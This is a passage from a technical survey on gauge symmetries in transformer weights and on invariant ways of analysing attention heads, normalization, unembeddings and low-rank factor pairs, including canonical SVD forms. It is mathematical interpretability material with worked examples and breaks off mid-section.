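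Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, with W_U = W_Eᵀ. If W_E has rank d, the new matrices SW_E and W_U S⁻¹ are still transposes of each other only when S is orthogonal. Sharing the matrix therefore rules out stretching, even without considering normalization.

### How normalization shrinks the freedom

RMSNorm divides a residual vector x by the root mean square of its d entries, which equals the length of x divided by √d, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If we ignore the gains and S preserves lengths, Sx and x have the same divisor, so S⁻¹ in the next matrix still cancels S. If S stretches some directions more than others, the divisors differ by a factor that depends on x, and no fixed matrix can correct for it. S must therefore be orthogonal. Multiplying everything the model writes to the stream by a common factor is also allowed, because the next normalization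 removes it, apart from the effect of a small constant that models add to the divisor.

The gains form a diagonal matrix D, which acts just before a reading matrix W. Since only the product WD matters, one can replace W with WD and set all the gains to 1. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) uses this folding step and then proves that the rule in the table gives an equivalent network for every orthogonal S. It uses this freedom to compress models by aligning the coordinates with the directions in which the stream varies most and deleting the coordinates that matter least. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on zero-shot tasks.

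LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). The change of basis S must therefore be an orthogonal matrix that maps the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative. This leaves essentially a rotation of the other d − 1 dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, van Nierop counts 293,761 degrees of freedom in this rotation. Adding the 1,179,648 inside the heads gives 1,473,409, or about 1.2% of the number of weights. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the same formula gives about 118 million after correcting for RoPE and RMSNorm. Without these corrections it gives 201 million, which is too high because RoPE removes most of the query-key freedom.

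Ashkboos and colleagues convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm before rotating them. They subtract the mean from each column of every writing matrix, so the stream has mean zero and LayerNorm's own mean subtraction has no effect. RMSNorm can then replace LayerNorm, which allows any orthogonal change of basis. Van Nierop's count omits a related redundancy. Every later component subtracts the mean before it reads the stream, so adding a multiple of the all-ones vector to any column of W_O or W_out doesn't change the model's output. This adds 46,080 redundant dimensions in GPT-2 Small.

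Folding mixes the gains into other matrices. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, instead considers which changes of basis are possible if the gains remain a separate list with one number per coordinate. Under an orthogonal S, the gain matrix becomes SDSᵀ, which must again be diagonal. With gains of 1 and 2, a rotation by 45 degrees fails this condition:

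```
S [1 0] Sᵀ = [ 1.5  −0.5]
  [0 2]      [−0.5   1.5]
```

Swapping the two coordinates swaps their gains, and flipping the sign of a coordinate leaves the gains unchanged. Sweeney proves that, unless two coordinates have equal gains in every normalization layer, S must be a signed permutation, which can only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. With LayerNorm, flipping only some signs would change the mean, so all signs must flip together or not at all. The exception for equal gains seems to matter little in practice. In five public RMSNorm models, up to 345 coordinates had tied gains within one layer, but no pair was tied in every layer.

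Numerical checks agree with the theory. Permitted reorderings and sign flips changed the output scores of seven models by at most 0.00013. In GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, independent sign flips changed its output scores by about 106.

For a stream of width 768, the freedom shrinks as follows:

| Normalization | Permitted S | Continuous dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | any invertible matrix | 589,824 |
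| RMSNorm, gains folded | orthogonal | 294,528 |
| LayerNorm, gains folded | orthogonal, preserving the all-ones direction up to sign | 293,761 |
| RMSNorm, gains separate | signed permutations | 0 |
| LayerNorm, gains separate | permutations, with one sign for all coordinates | 0 |

Folding is always possible, so every rotation still leads to some set of weights with the same function, and the zeros do not mean that these networks have fewer equivalent versions. Sweeney's theorem covers only changes that keep each gain attached to its coordinate and otherwise follow the read and write rules. A claim about coordinate 17 of the stream therefore has a definite meaning, up to order and sign, only if the stored gains are treated as part of what the claim describes.

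Cosines between residual vectors are more reliable, because orthogonal matrices preserve them. Normalization also makes it simpler to compare steering vectors with linear probes, which researchers often store in the same format. A steering vector v, which is added to the stream to change the model's behaviour, becomes Sv. A linear probe w, which reads off a property as wᵀx, becomes S⁻ᵀw. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that no nonzero map turns probes into steering vectors consistently for every invertible S. When S is orthogonal, the two rules coincide, so the cosine between a probe and a steering vector is well defined.

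The cosines between stored unembedding vectors, however, can change without changing the function the network computes. One can halve a gain of the final normalization and double the matching column of W_U, which stretches every unembedding vector along one coordinate, as in the word-embedding example. Folding the final gains into W_U before computing cosines removes this ambiguity.

### Shifting every unembedding vector

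The softmax adds one more redundancy. Let h be the final residual vector after normalization and u_y the unembedding vector of token y, so that the probability of y is proportional to exp(hᵀu_y). Adding the same vector b to every u_y adds hᵀb to every score, which the softmax cancels, just as the attention softmax cancels a head's key bias. A model with a separate unembedding matrix therefore has d more redundant dimensions. If W_U and W_E share weights, the shift is not redundant, because it would also change the model's input.

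Adding the same vector b to every token's unembedding vector makes the cosine between two of them arbitrary, even when the basis is fixed. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both changes it to 0.8, and subtracting (½, ½) from both changes it to −1. The difference between the vectors is (1, −1) in all three cases. Similarly, b affects how much a layer raises the score of "queen", but not how much it raises that score relative to the score of "king".

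### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, combine this shift with a change of basis. For any invertible A and any b, replacing u_y with Au_y + b and h with A⁻ᵀh leaves every probability unchanged. Since the training objective depends only on the probabilities, they conclude that it gives ordinary angles between unembedding vectors no special status. (A transformer with RMSNorm can realize only some of these matrices A without extra parts, but its final gains are enough to change the angles.)

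They therefore look for an inner product uᵀMv, a generalized dot product, that fits the structure of language. They describe a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male–female, and represent it by the shared direction of differences such as u_queen − u_king. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male–female and English–French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but English–French and English–Russian are not. A causal inner product makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal. This is useful for steering, because adding M times a concept's unembedding direction to h changes that concept without changing concepts separable from it.

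To find M, Park and colleagues assume that the values of any two separable concepts are uncorrelated across tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. For example, a French word would be no more likely than an English one to refer to a man. They then set M = Cov⁻¹, where Cov is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. This amounts to whitening the vectors with A = Cov^(−½), so that the new vectors vary equally in all directions. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, likewise calls whitening hidden states a choice of gauge.

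This inner product fixes the gauge up to rotations. When each token's vector x becomes Ax + b, Cov becomes A Cov Aᵀ, and A cancels in uᵀCov⁻¹v for any two differences u and v between token vectors. Weighting tokens by how often they occur in text would give a different covariance matrix and different angles, but those angles would be just as invariant. Park and colleagues prefer uniform weights because concepts that can vary freely may still be correlated in ordinary text.

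Even under Park and colleagues' assumption, the inner product is not unique, because orthogonality leaves d numbers undetermined (4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B). They set all of these to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so. The derivation also requires d mutually separable concepts, but their experiments use 27. Because the derivation starts from the softmax, it covers only the last step of the model.

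In LLaMA-2 7B, most of the 27 concept directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Most separable pairs were also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, which surprised Park and colleagues. The choice of inner product mattered more in Gemma-2B, where only the causal inner product showed the expected pattern. In a steering test, adding the male–female vector to h after the prompt "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen" without making "King" more likely relative to "king". This test adds little independent evidence because only dot products and a softmax follow h, so the change in the relative scores of "King" and "king" is just the inner product of the steering vector and the difference between their unembedding vectors.

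### Does whitening reveal structure or create it?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. If the residual stream had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented concepts would satisfy the predicted relations. Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, with typical cosines of about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.016 for LLaMA-2 7B.

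The researchers tested this mainly on a follow-up paper about hierarchies of concepts, which uses the same whitening. Words for joy lay near zero on the axis for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Categories of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" showed the same geometry as real categories, as did untrained unembedding matrices.

This is a strong objection to treating orthogonality as a sign that a model keeps two concepts apart, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still does for near-zero values. The departures from orthogonality that Park and colleagues report are not clear evidence either. Their verb concepts form a visible block, but several start from the same words, such as "accept" to "accepts" and "accept" to "accepted". Two such differences would have a cosine of 0.5 even if all token vectors were orthogonal and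 equally long.

The objection does not apply to their finding that, for 26 of the 27 concepts, the difference between the words of a pair aligned much better with the direction estimated from the other pairs than differences between random words did. Whitening alone would not produce this in an untrained matrix, at least where the pairs have no words in common. The evidence that concepts have directions is therefore stronger than the evidence that the angles between those directions are meaningful. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* treats the dispute as a question of which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality.

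Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether whitening helps carry a concept direction from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3% of cases. A control that kept the covariance matrix's eigenvalues but randomized its eigenvectors did so in 51.0%. Whitening therefore brought no benefit on this task, but the result is limited evidence about the causal inner product. They compute their matrix without subtracting the mean unembedding and add a multiple of the identity, so it lacks the invariance that justifies Cov⁻¹. They also appear to apply Cov^(−½) to differences between final-layer activations, which should transform with the inverse matrix, Cov^½, under Park and colleagues' rule.

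## Working only with products

The simplest way to deal with gauge freedom is to draw conclusions only from the product of the factors. This loses no information about the function. Full-rank factor pairs with the same product all lie on one orbit, so, as Kim points out, the product determines every invariant.

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) also proposes designing and training attention layers this way, in terms of W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V. The proposal is mathematical and includes no benchmarks. The paper counts only rotations as query-key freedom because it applies the same matrix to queries and keys. If the keys are instead multiplied by the inverse transpose of the queries' matrix, that matrix can be any invertible one. Working with the product W_QᵀW_K removes this larger freedom as well.

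### From tokens to tokens

Elhage and colleagues apply the strategy to small transformers with attention layers and no neuron layers. The rows and columns of a QK or OV product stand for coordinates of the residual stream, which mean little to a reader. They therefore also multiply by the embedding and unembedding matrices, which gives two matrices with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry:

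W_EᵀW_QᵀW_K W_E and W_U W_O W_V W_E.

Each entry of the first product is the attention score between two tokens, ignoring position. Each entry of the second is how much attending to one token raises the next-token score of another. Changes of basis inside the head and in the residual stream cancel in both products.

In a one-layer model, large entries in the two matrices correspond to patterns in text. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The first matrix makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the second raises the probability of "mind" and "bay" when the head attends to "keep". The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither matrix involves all three words. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their models.

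With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so they also looked for a summary. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the second matrix has a positive eigenvalue, attending to some combination of tokens raises the scores of the same combination, which is a form of copying. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. In a one-layer model, 10 of 12 heads were classified as copying based on their eigenvalues, and inspecting the entries gave the same result.

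Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that every token promotes itself. The matrix

```
[−1  −2]
[ 3   4]
```

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat the test as strong evidence, not proof.

The softmax adds a complication that they do not discuss. If the unembedding matrix is separate from the embedding matrix, adding the same vector to every unembedding vector doesn't change the softmax output, but it adds a constant to each column of the second matrix, which generally changes the eigenvalues. Subtracting the mean unembedding vector first would remove this ambiguity. Another of their tests measures how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's score. The ambiguity doesn't affect this test because it compares only entries within a column.

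### A transpose in place of an inverse

Dar, Geva and colleagues, in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), extend the approach to all the weights of larger models, including neuron layers. In models such as GPT-2 that use W_Eᵀ as the unembedding matrix, they describe a residual vector x by its scores for all vocabulary entries, x̂ = W_Eᵀx. Rewriting a weight matrix in these coordinates requires a matrix C with CW_Eᵀ = I, which recovers x from x̂ as x = Cx̂. The QK product P can then be rewritten exactly as CᵀPC, and the OV product M exactly as W_EᵀMC.

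In their interpretation experiments, however, Dar and colleagues use W_E in place of C. This substitution is exact only if W_E W_Eᵀ = I, which would require the token embeddings to be spread equally over all directions. It also transforms incorrectly when S changes the residual basis. C becomes SC, but the transpose of the unembedding matrix becomes S⁻ᵀW_E, and the two rules agree only when S is orthogonal. Weight sharing already restricts GPT-2 to orthogonal changes, so the word lists for GPT-2 do not depend on the basis, but they still do not describe the exact coordinates.

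For the QK product, the expression W_EᵀPW_E equals the first matrix of Elhage and colleagues. It correctly gives the score between two token embeddings, but it only approximates how the head treats an arbitrary residual vector described by its vocabulary scores.

Dar and colleagues chose the transpose because the exact inverse gave less readable lists when they picked the largest entries. They suspect that the transpose works because training uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. In GPT-2 Medium, one head's largest entries paired "Anne", "Marie" and "Elizabeth" with "woman", "women" and "girl". The team selected such heads by hand from the model's 384 heads, so the examples show that some heads are readable but not how many are.

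Vocabulary coordinates also allow comparisons between separately trained models, whose residual bases are unrelated. The method matched each layer of one BERT language model to the corresponding layer of another trained from a different random seed. Dar and colleagues also joined a film-review classifier to a model never trained on the task, using the vocabulary to translate between them. In 30% of cases, the combination reached 70% accuracy without further training.

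### What survives which change

A quantity describes the function only if it survives both changes of basis inside a head and the permitted changes of the residual basis:

| Quantity | Basis inside the head | Basis of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the QK or OV product | survives | survives |
| Vocabulary-to-vocabulary entries | survive | survive |
| Eigenvalues of the OV product | survive | survive |
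| Column spaces of W_O, W_Qᵀ, W_Kᵀ and W_Vᵀ | survive | move with the basis |
| Singular values of the QK or OV product | survive | survive orthogonal changes only |
| Eigenvalues of the QK product | survive | survive orthogonal changes only |
| Norm of W_Q, W_K, W_V or W_O | changes | survives orthogonal changes only |
| Cosine between two keys | changes | survives |

The eigenvalues of the two products behave differently under a change of basis in the residual stream because the OV product maps the residual stream to itself, while the QK product takes two residual vectors and returns a number. In models with RMSNorm or LayerNorm, only orthogonal changes of basis remain after the gains are folded into the weights, so singular values are well defined. Folding usually changes the singular values, so two researchers who handle the gains differently can report different values for the same head.

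The cosine between two keys survives changes of the residual basis because the keys themselves do not change. Inside the head, the situation is worse than a poor choice of cosine. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proves that no fixed inner product on keys is invariant. Let b(k, k′) be any candidate, linear in each key. Multiplying W_K by c and dividing W_Q by c preserves the function and turns every key k into ck. Invariance would require

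b(k, k′) = b(ck, ck′) = c²b(k, k′) for every c > 0,

so b must be zero for all keys. The proof also holds with RoPE, since uniform scaling commutes with rotations. Uniform scaling leaves cosines alone, but uneven stretching changes them, and RoPE still permits that between planes.

This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory during text generation by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarities. Two sets of weights for the same model can lead it to delete different tokens. An invariant alternative measures the distance between keys k₁ and k₂ by

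d² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the model's queries q. This is the mean squared change in attention score when one key replaces the other. It does not contradict the proof, because Ω is not fixed: it changes with the queries and cancels the change in the keys. The argument establishes only that the new rule is consistent, and leaves open whether it would delete better tokens than KeyDiff, whose practical performance the paper does not dispute.

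### Comparing heads by subspace

Heads in different layers communicate through the residual stream. An earlier head writes into the column space of its W_O, and a later head's queries, keys and values read from the column spaces of W_Qᵀ, W_Kᵀ and W_Vᵀ. Elhage and colleagues measure the connection through the keys with a composition score,

‖P′M‖ / (‖P′‖ ‖M‖),

where M is the earlier head's OV product, P′ is the later head's QK product, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score survives every change of basis inside the heads. Since it weights directions by their singular values, a few strong directions can dominate it.

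Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, keep only the subspaces. Let the columns of U and U′ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, each of dimension r. The singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the principal angles, which describe how the subspaces are tilted against each other. The projection kernel is the sum of their squares:

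cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_r = ‖UᵀU′‖².

The overlap ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to r for identical ones. A gauge transformation does not change it, because replacing W_O with W_O F preserves the column space, and any two valid choices of U for that space differ by an orthogonal matrix, which does not change the norm. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream, the expected overlap is 64²/768, or about 5.3.

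Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the kernel on heads with known roles in a task where the model must choose between two names to complete a sentence. They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and scored how well the ranking put heads with known roles first, using the area under the precision-recall curve. The averages over connections to queries, keys and values were:

| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score | Same score on single factors |
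|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.303 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 | 0.222 |

In GPT-2 Small, 36 of the 144 heads had known roles, so a random ranking would score about 0.25. The last column uses single factors such as W_Q and W_O instead of the products, which makes its scores depend on the gauge. They are still higher than those of the invariant composition score in all three models, so invariance alone does not make a measure informative. The kernel did best on average, but for connections to values in GPT-2 Small it scored 0.289, while a measure based on aligning the stored factors scored 0.428. All these results depend on role labels from a single task.

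Yamagiwa and colleagues object to the composition score partly because it changes when one inserts an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads. The same objection applies to the kernel, since the insertion amounts to a change of the residual basis, which also changes the kernel unless the matrix is orthogonal. The kernel also discards all strengths, so a head that writes almost nothing can have the same value as one that writes a great deal.

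### Computing with thin factors

None of these calculations requires the full d × d product. If BAx = λx with λ ≠ 0, multiplying by A gives AB(Ax) = λ(Ax), so BA and AB have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues use this to replace a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix with a 64 × 64 one.

Singular values need a different formula. The squared nonzero singular values of BA are the eigenvalues of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), another r × r matrix, and their sum is the squared Frobenius norm. For the transformed pair in the first worked example,

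```
(BG)ᵀ(BG) = [4 4]    (G⁻¹A)(G⁻¹A)ᵀ = [10 −9]    product = [ 4 0]
            [4 5]                    [−9  9]              [−5 9]
```

The eigenvalues of the product are 4 and 9, so the singular values are 2 and 3, as for the original pair. Composition scores work similarly. Multiplying the later head's W_K by the earlier head's W_O gives an r × r matrix, and the only other matrices needed are W_Q W_Qᵀ from the later head and W_V W_Vᵀ from the earlier one.

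Swapping the factors is valid for eigenvalues but not for norms. In the example, AB has Frobenius norm √13 for the original pair and √14 for the transformed one, while the norm of BA is √13 for both. Elhage and colleagues swapped the factors when computing norms in the software behind their diagram of composition scores, so the diagram showed a gauge-dependent quantity. The corrected diagram still showed the main connection, from a head that attends to the previous token to heads that continue repeated sequences. It also showed that two of the heads that continue sequences rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

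### A gradient score for the product

Gradients with respect to single factors also depend on the gauge. Kim derives a score that does not, for any full-rank pair that affects the loss only through M = BA. Let Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to the entries of M. The chain rule gives the gradients that training software computes for the factors:

D_A = BᵀZ and D_B = ZAᵀ.

Small changes in the factors change M by (dB)A + B(dA). They can therefore reach only some directions in the space of m × n matrices, and the score is the size of the part of Z that lies in those directions. Two projections describe this part. Let Π_B = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ project onto the column space of B, and Π_A = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A onto the row space of A. The reachable part of Z is

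Π_B Z + ZΠ_A − Π_B ZΠ_A,

where the last term removes what the first two both contain. Z depends only on the product, and the projections depend only on subspaces that no G can change, so the whole expression is invariant.

Splitting it into perpendicular pieces shows that its squared size is ‖Π_B Z‖² + ‖ZΠ_A‖² − ‖Π_B ZΠ_A‖². Substituting the factor gradients eliminates Z, which would be expensive to compute:

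score² = tr((BᵀB)⁻¹D_A D_Aᵀ) + tr((AAᵀ)⁻¹D_BᵀD_B) − tr((AAᵀ)⁻¹Ψᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹Ψ), with Ψ = D_A Aᵀ.

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Beyond the usual gradients, the formula needs only products of thin matrices and two r × r inverses.

For single numbers x and y with loss ½(xy − 1)², the score reduces to |xy − 1|. It is 1 everywhere on the orbit xy = 2, but the ordinary gradient has length 2 at x = y = √2 and about 10 at x = 10, y = 0.2.

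The score is zero exactly when both factor gradients are zero. It is undefined at the usual start of LoRA training, where B = 0 and so BᵀB has no inverse. It measures a head or adapter as a whole, so it cannot rank the inner coordinates. Invariance does not ensure that the lowest-scoring heads are the ones whose removal degrades the model least, and only experiments can establish that.

### What products leave out

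The product BA does not determine the role of each inner coordinate. BA is a sum of r terms, each the product of a column of B and the matching row of A, and Dar and colleagues interpret these terms individually as "subheads". Kim proves that a gauge transformation preserves the set of terms only if G just reorders and rescales the coordinates. Any other G gives different subheads for the same head, so the word lists for subheads are less reliable than those for whole heads. The SVD of BA splits it in a way that does not depend on the factors, but whether the resulting directions are meaningful is an empirical question.

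With RoPE, a head has a different QK product W_QᵀR_τW_K for every relative position τ. A context of 2,048 tokens gives 2,048 of them, but they have a common structure. Take one plane that turns by an angle θ per token, and let q₁, q₂ and k₁, k₂ be its rows in W_Q and W_K. Its contribution is

cos(τθ)(q₁ᵀk₁ + q₂ᵀk₂) + sin(τθ)(q₂ᵀk₁ − q₁ᵀk₂).

The two matrices in brackets do not depend on τ, and they are invariant if every plane has its own speed. A head with 32 planes therefore needs 64 fixed matrices, each of rank at most 2, instead of one product per distance. Kim's formula still applies to the value-output pair, but it does not give the gradient of a single product for these query-key pairs, because the loss depends on the whole family of products.

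Neuron layers limit this approach more, because a nonlinear function separates W_in from W_out. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Products can still be formed on either side of the function. Elhage and colleagues point out that, in a one-layer model without normalization, W_in W_E gives the effect of each token on each neuron's input, and W_in W_O W_V W_E gives the effect of a token that a head attends to. On the output side, W_U W_out gives each neuron's direct effect on the next-token scores. All three products are indexed by neuron, so interpreting them requires knowing what each neuron does.

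## Choosing one standard factor pair

Software usually stores factors because the full product is much larger, and some methods take factors as input. Researchers who want the stored numbers to depend only on the product must impose a condition on the factors. The weakest condition in this section removes one dimension of freedom, and the strictest leaves a single pair. Both factors have rank r unless stated otherwise.

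### From one scale to a rotation

The weakest condition requires the two factors to have equal norms, ‖B‖ = ‖A‖. Multiplying B by c = √(‖A‖/‖B‖) and dividing A by c achieves this. For the worked pair of the first section, ‖B‖ = √5 and ‖A‖ = √10, so c is about 1.19. This scaling removes only one of the r² dimensions of gauge freedom, so equivalent pairs can still differ substantially. For example, after scaling, the squared entries of both factors sum to 14.1 for the original pair and 26.2 for the transformed pair (BG, G⁻¹A).

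A thin QR factorization removes much more of the freedom. It writes B = QR, where Q has the same shape as B and perpendicular columns of length one, and R is an r × r matrix with zeros below the diagonal. Replacing B with Q and A with RA preserves the product and moves all the scale into the second factor, so RA has the same singular values as BA. The columns of QG stay perpendicular and of length one only if GᵀG = I, so the remaining freedom consists of rotations and reflections, which have r(r − 1)/2 dimensions, or 2,016 for r = 64. Both versions of the worked pair happen to give the same Q, because the G that relates them has a zero below the diagonal and positive numbers on it. Another G would generally give a rotated Q.

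Balanced factors share the strength evenly, with BᵀB = AAᵀ. On the diagonal, this means that each column of B is as long as the matching row of A. An orthogonal G preserves the condition, since both sides turn into Gᵀ(BᵀB)G. No other G does. To see this, let S = BᵀB = AAᵀ and suppose that BG and G⁻¹A are balanced too. Then GᵀSG = G⁻¹SG⁻ᵀ, so H = GGᵀ satisfies HSH = S. Multiplying by S^½ on both sides gives

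(S^½HS^½)² = S².

A symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues has only one square root that is also symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so S^½HS^½ = S. Therefore H = I, and G is orthogonal.

### Balanced factors have the smallest entries

Among all pairs with a given product, the balanced ones have the smallest sum of squared entries, and the minimum is twice the sum of the singular values. For a proof, write BA = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have r columns each. The columns of B lie in the space that the columns of U span, so ‖BᵀU‖ = ‖B‖, and likewise ‖AV‖ = ‖A‖. Since UᵀBAV = Σ, expanding a square gives

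‖BᵀU − AV‖² = ‖B‖² + ‖A‖² − 2(σ₁ + … + σ_r).

The left side is never negative, so ‖B‖² + ‖A‖² is at least 2(σ₁ + … + σ_r), with equality exactly when BᵀU = AV. The pair UΣ^½, Σ^½Vᵀ reaches this minimum, because BᵀU and AV both equal Σ^½. Every pair that reaches the minimum is balanced, because BᵀU = AV gives BᵀB = BᵀUUᵀB = AVVᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. Every balanced pair also reaches the minimum, because it differs from UΣ^½, Σ^½Vᵀ only by an orthogonal matrix, which changes neither norm.

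The worked product has singular values 3 and 2, which makes the minimum 10. The original pair has a sum of 15 and the transformed pair 28. (Weight decay penalizes this same sum, so it favours balance.)

*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) gives a shorter proof from two known inequalities. The nuclear norm of BA, which is the sum of its singular values, is at most ‖B‖‖A‖, which is at most ½(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²). Equal total norms are not enough because they turn only the second inequality into an equality. *Scalable Algorithms for Tractable Schatten Quasi-Norm Minimization* (2016) credits the result to Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola. It states the result for any inner dimension at least as large as the rank of the product, so the result also covers adapters that do not use their full rank.

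### The balanced SVD pair

To remove the rotation, one can also require BᵀB to be diagonal, with its entries in descending order. The factors are then B = UΣ^½ and A = Σ^½Vᵀ, so BᵀB = AAᵀ = Σ. Mishra and colleagues give this pair as one of infinitely many. If the singular values all differ, an orthogonal G preserves Σ only if it is diagonal with entries ±1, which leaves 2^r choices of sign and no continuous freedom.

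In training experiments, Morrow deliberately gives up the canonical form. He computes the balanced SVD pair, then uses one more SVD to rotate it as close as possible to the original weights. The result is balanced but depends on those weights, so two equivalent heads can still end up with different factors. This is useful for disturbing a training run as little as possible, but not for comparing two finished networks.

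Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read But Never Write*, put adapters into balanced SVD form before training a small matrix that connects the inner coordinates of one adapter to those of another. They state that the only remaining freedom is rotation among directions with equal singular values, but the sign of each direction is also free. Flipping an inner direction of one adapter flips the signs of the corresponding entries in the connecting matrix, so those entries depend on an arbitrary choice unless a rule fixes the signs.

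### Getting the SVD from the factors

Computing the SVD does not require the full product. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, use this procedure for LoRA adapters, and Li and colleagues use the same one:

1. Compute thin QR factorizations B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
2. Multiply the two small factors to get the r × r core C = R_B R_Aᵀ.
3. Compute the SVD of the core, C = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
4. Set U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂.

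The result is an SVD of the product because BA = Q_B C Q_Aᵀ = (Q_B Û)Σ(Q_A V̂)ᵀ, and multiplying by Q_B or Q_A preserves lengths and angles. The balanced factors are then UΣ^½ and Σ^½Vᵀ, where U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂.

For the transformed pair, whose factors have rows (2, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −3, 0), (0, 3, 0), the first two steps give

```
Q_B = [1 0]    R_B = [2 2]    Q_A = 1/√10 [ 1 3]    R_A = 1/√10 [10 −9]
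      [0 1]          [0 1]                [−3 1]                [ 0  3]
      [0 0]                               [ 0 0]

C = R_B R_Aᵀ = 1/√10 [ 2 6]
                     [−9 3]
```

The rows of C are perpendicular and have lengths 2 and 3, so these are the singular values. In descending order, the left directions of C are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the right directions are (−3, 1)/√10 and (1, 3)/√10. Multiplying by Q_B and Q_A turns both sets into (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The standard pair is therefore

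```
UΣ^½ = [0  √2]    Σ^½Vᵀ = [0  √3 0]
       [√3 0 ]            [√2 0  0]
       [0  0 ]
```

Its product is diag(2, 3, 0), and its squared entries add up to 10. The core for the original pair, diag(2, 3), looks quite different from C, but the procedure ends with the same factors up to signs.

The QR steps take on the order of (m + n)r² operations and the small SVD on the order of r³, while forming the product takes mnr multiplications. For a rank-8 adapter on a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, this procedure takes roughly 0.4 million operations and forming the product takes 75 million. For a 64-dimensional head in a stream of width 768, the ratio is only about 6, although a direct SVD of the full product would take far more operations than forming it. In Han and colleagues' timings, this procedure took a median of 0.78 milliseconds and a direct SVD took 73. The two methods agreed to about five decimal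 places in single precision.

The QR route is also more accurate than computing the eigenvalues of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), which are the squared singular values. In single precision, squaring makes singular values below about 1/4000 of the largest indistinguishable from rounding error.

If an ordinary head has biases, they should be included in the calculation as extra columns of its matrices. The key bias is redundant and should be set to zero so that equivalent heads get the same standard form.

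### A rule for the signs

Flipping the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves σ_k u_k v_kᵀ unchanged. A simple rule for choosing the signs is to find the entry of u_k with the largest absolute value, taking the first if there is a tie. If that entry is negative, both vectors are flipped. In the worked example, these entries are all positive, so no flips are needed.

The rule has to be applied to the final U and V. Han and colleagues prove that equivalent adapters get the same decomposition under a fixed convention for signs and order. Using the same software every time is not such a convention, because equivalent pairs produce different cores, as the example shows, and an SVD routine can return different signs for those cores.

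The rule can also make nearly identical vectors point in nearly opposite directions. For example, it leaves (0.71, −0.70) unchanged but flips (0.70, −0.71) to (−0.70, 0.71). A better rule could move these jumps but not remove them. A vector rotated gradually through 180 degrees ends on the line where it started, pointing the other way. Any rule that picks one direction for each line must therefore switch directions somewhere during the rotation.

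Quantities that do not depend on the signs chosen for u_k and v_k, such as the absolute value of a cosine or the whole component u_k v_kᵀ, are safer to use where possible. For an OV product, the sign of u_kᵀv_k is also safe, because flipping both vectors leaves it unchanged. It is positive when the component writes along the direction it reads and negative when it writes against that direction.

### The identity-block form

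Even the signs disappear if one fixes some of the entries of A directly. Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Physics*, do this for small networks that simulate a quantum field on a grid. Split A into [A₁ | A₂], where A₁ contains the first r columns. If A₁ is invertible, choosing G = A₁ gives the pair

BA₁ and [I | A′], with A′ = A₁⁻¹A₂.

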